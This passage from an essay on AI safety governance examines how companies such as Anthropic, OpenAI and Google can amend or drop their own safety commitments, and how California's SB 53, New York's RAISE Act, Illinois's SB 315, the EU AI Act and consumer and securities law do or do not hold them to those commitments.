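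A safety framework depends on the people who apply it as well as on its text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the company weakened its framework without amending it, because nothing in an ordinary policy stops executives from reassigning the staff who carry it out.

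### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January, and assigned technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said that the postponed training was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

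Anthropic paused alone nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. Amodei presented the steps as voluntary and did not rely on the policy's promises to delay. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence making clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rule that compels it. The pause came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when delay was likely to worry new investors.

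A voluntary pause is also easier to end than one a policy requires. Anthropic can resume releases without a board vote on the policy, a new published version or an entry in the log. Amodei writes that the company hopes to "formalize" the steps over time, and the 14-day wait already has the form of a rule. Until the company writes them into its policy, outsiders will find it hard to say what would count as breaking them.

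### Pledges whose makers moved on

AI developers made some of their best-known promises outside their safety frameworks. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

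Both men, the two people best placed to insist on the pledge, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never supplied the promised share. Nobody announced that the pledge was over. It had no amendment clause, schedule or published accounts.

OpenAI could argue that it still has time to meet its pledge, since the four years end in July 2027. The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, measured in July 2023. The company's capacity has grown so much since then that it may already have used that amount on alignment, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause was at least easier to track, because the company published the old text, the new text and the date of the change.

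Google's weapons pledge also began as a promise by executives. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders obtained an assurance that the military would not use their technology. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that Google would adapt its approach as it learned.

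Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind and now its head, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. That July the company won a defence contract worth up to $200 million for AI in general, not specifically for weapons. Hassabis had helped to obtain Google's assurance in 2014, so he could perhaps release the company from it, but he could not do this on behalf of employees who had stayed because of the 2018 principles. Google did not need those employees' consent to change the principles.

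## Laws that hold a company to a policy it may rewrite

Until 2026, an AI developer that broke its own safety policy was usually not accountable to anyone outside the company, unless it had broken a contract or deceived someone. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that penalise a company for breaking its policy, which the company still writes and may amend. These laws resemble the *Accardi* doctrine, under which officials must follow their own regulations until they change them.

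### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

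The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it updates the framework. The Act leaves the company to decide how dangerous a model may be and how strong the safeguards must be.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore act on a change before anyone outside the company has seen it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act does not define "material modification". The Act also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could probably justify a change by stating, truthfully, that its competitors are ahead.

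Other clauses make it harder to hide a change. By the time the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the steps it took under its framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework or how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

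Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The Act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

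Companies can also dispute what their frameworks require. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

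### The board drops its rule on Monday

Suppose SB 53 covers the company with the seven-member board, the hazardous product is a new AI model, and the company's published framework contains the rule requiring the safeguard. On Monday four directors vote to delete the rule so that the company can release the model without the safeguard on Tuesday.

The Act appears to allow this. The company must publish its report on the model by the time of the release on Tuesday, but it has 30 days from the vote to publish the amended framework and its justification. By that deadline, the model will have been on sale for 29 days. In the earlier example, having to publish a reason cost the company $4 million in orders, but a reason published a month after the release cannot deter people who have already bought the model.

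If the chief executive instead released the model on Monday morning and the board voted that afternoon, the company would break its framework, much as Bork broke a regulation by firing Cox before revoking it. But the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, and early release was worth $10 million to the company.

It is less clear whether the amendment counts before the company publishes it. On Tuesday the website might still show the old rule, and the attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published. The company would answer that allowing 30 days to publish a change is pointless unless the change can take effect first. The company's reading seems more natural, but advertising a safeguard while selling a model without it could easily mislead people, so a careful lawyer would publish the new text on Monday night.

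SB 53 may also give some force to restrictions on repeal that company law does not enforce. In Delaware, a board resolution cannot validly require six votes for its own repeal. But under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company updates it, and the company must comply with the framework. If a company promised in its published framework that any change would need six votes and three months' notice, a four-vote repeal would still be valid, but the company would arguably have violated SB 53 and would have to pay a penalty.

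The three outvoted directors, the hospitals that buy the model and the patients it might injure cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. Even if the amendment was lawful, an employee who works on the most serious risks could warn the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But the Act does not itself authorise the attorney general to stop a release. California's unfair competition law allows court orders against unlawful business practices, which might help if the company had broken its framework, but probably not if it had properly amended the framework first.

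### New York's abandoned minimum

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever the developer's own policy allowed. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Repealing its own policy would not have protected a developer from a court order.

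That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, drops the ban on unreasonable risk and the provision for court orders. Like California's law, it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks and gives them 30 days to publish and justify a change. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

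A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act, including extra reporting and publication requirements. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the Act, introduced a bill that would direct the office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). This suggests that the final Act does not set such a minimum.

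### Illinois's auditors

Illinois used the same template but added an independent check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to have a framework from January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and report any material departures from the Act's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit.

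An auditor could discover that a company released a model before amending its rule, or skipped a test it had promised. This helps because an attorney general can hardly penalise a breach that nobody outside the company has noticed. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, including the duty to follow the framework, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If the board lawfully weakened its rule in March, the auditor could find in December that the company had fully complied with the weaker rule.

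### Europe's standard for updates

None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety that a company must keep when it amends its framework. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they cannot remove this duty by changing their own policies. The EU's Code of Practice gives them one way to comply, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose others.

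Developers that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and they commit to keeping their frameworks at that level. When they change a framework, they must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has had the power to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls.

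The board could still delete its rule, but if the company sold the model in Europe, it might have to convince a regulator that the remaining safeguards were good enough. This sets a minimum, but an imprecise one, because companies that sign the Code propose their own criteria for acceptable risk and the Commission has to decide whether a change goes too far.

| Law | Framework duty enforceable from | When a company changes its framework | Maximum penalty | Minimum level of safety |
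|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Same as California, with a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2026 | Under the Code, send the change to the AI Office within five business days | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | A general duty to mitigate systemic risks |

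### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, but Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House and the Federal Trade Commission later published proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its own, broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

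Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the effort to pass a federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on their first draft, from June. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not yet released the full text.

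Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. That makes Congress less likely to override the state laws entirely, but a federal law could still replace some of their requirements.

### Keeping two documents

A company that must comply with its framework has a reason to separate what the law requires from what it hopes to do. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

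If a promise appears only in a company's voluntary policy and not in its SB 53 framework, SB 53 probably lets the company withdraw it without a justification, and breaking it is probably not a failure to comply with the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and explained why at length, but SB 53 may not have required the explanation.

The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include the voluntary policy, since that policy also sets out protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The argument is plausible, but the Act requires "a" framework, and a company that has clearly identified one can say it has met its duty. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers what a company tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary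 policy while secretly ignoring it could therefore still be liable.

### Deceiving customers

A company's public promises can make it liable even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

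In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 the company began renting this information to marketers. It then rewrote the policy to permit the rentals and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one.

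The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its original promise and treated them unfairly by applying the change retroactively. To settle, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed to get customers' express consent before applying such a change to information it already held. It could still offer new customers different terms.

*Gateway* applies quite well to hospitals that bought a model because it came with a safeguard. If the company changed its policy and then switched the safeguard off, it would be changing the terms after the hospitals had relied on them. But the case has little bearing on a new model that the company openly sells without the safeguard, since buyers can read the new policy first. It has even less bearing on people who might be harmed but never bought anything, because they were not customers whom the company misled. The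 case was settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

### Misleading investors

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 added investors to the groups that could sue over false claims about safety. If the document a company files to sell shares contains a materially false statement, investors who bought those shares can recover their losses, generally without proving that the company knew it was false. Directors can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation. A federal law that protects many forecasts by listed companies does not cover initial public offerings.

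When investors sue over a company's broken policy, courts distinguish statements of fact from statements of aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing a code of ethics that its chief executive then broke, because it considered such a code "inherently aspirational". But after an explosion killed 29 miners at the coal company Massey Energy in 2010, a judge let investors proceed with a claim that Massey had misrepresented its safety record, including its accident rates. Massey's new owner later settled the case for $265 million.

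A developer that tells investors "we test every model for biological risks before release" therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that writes "safety is central to our mission". But neither statement prevents the company from openly changing its policy later. Investors sue over losses on their shares, so they would have little to claim if dropping a safeguard made the share price rise.

### The White House accord

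On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

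The accord calls for an auditor, which California's law does not. But no attorney general could penalise a company for breaking the accord by dismissing its auditor. A company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord might still be liable for deceiving them.

### Promising less

Most of these laws penalise a company for breaking or misrepresenting its promises, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two developers both test their models every four months. One promised in its framework to test every three months, and the other promised to test "at appropriate intervals". The first has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't. The first developer's lawyers will suggest copying the second's wording, or moving the three-month target into a voluntary document.

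Vague promises have drawbacks too. Customers and recruits may prefer a company that makes definite commitments, and New York's law requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires only a description. Still, a company that writes a strict framework takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising less. Minimum standards like those in Gounardes's bill would reduce this disadvantage, because companies would have to meet them whatever they had promised.
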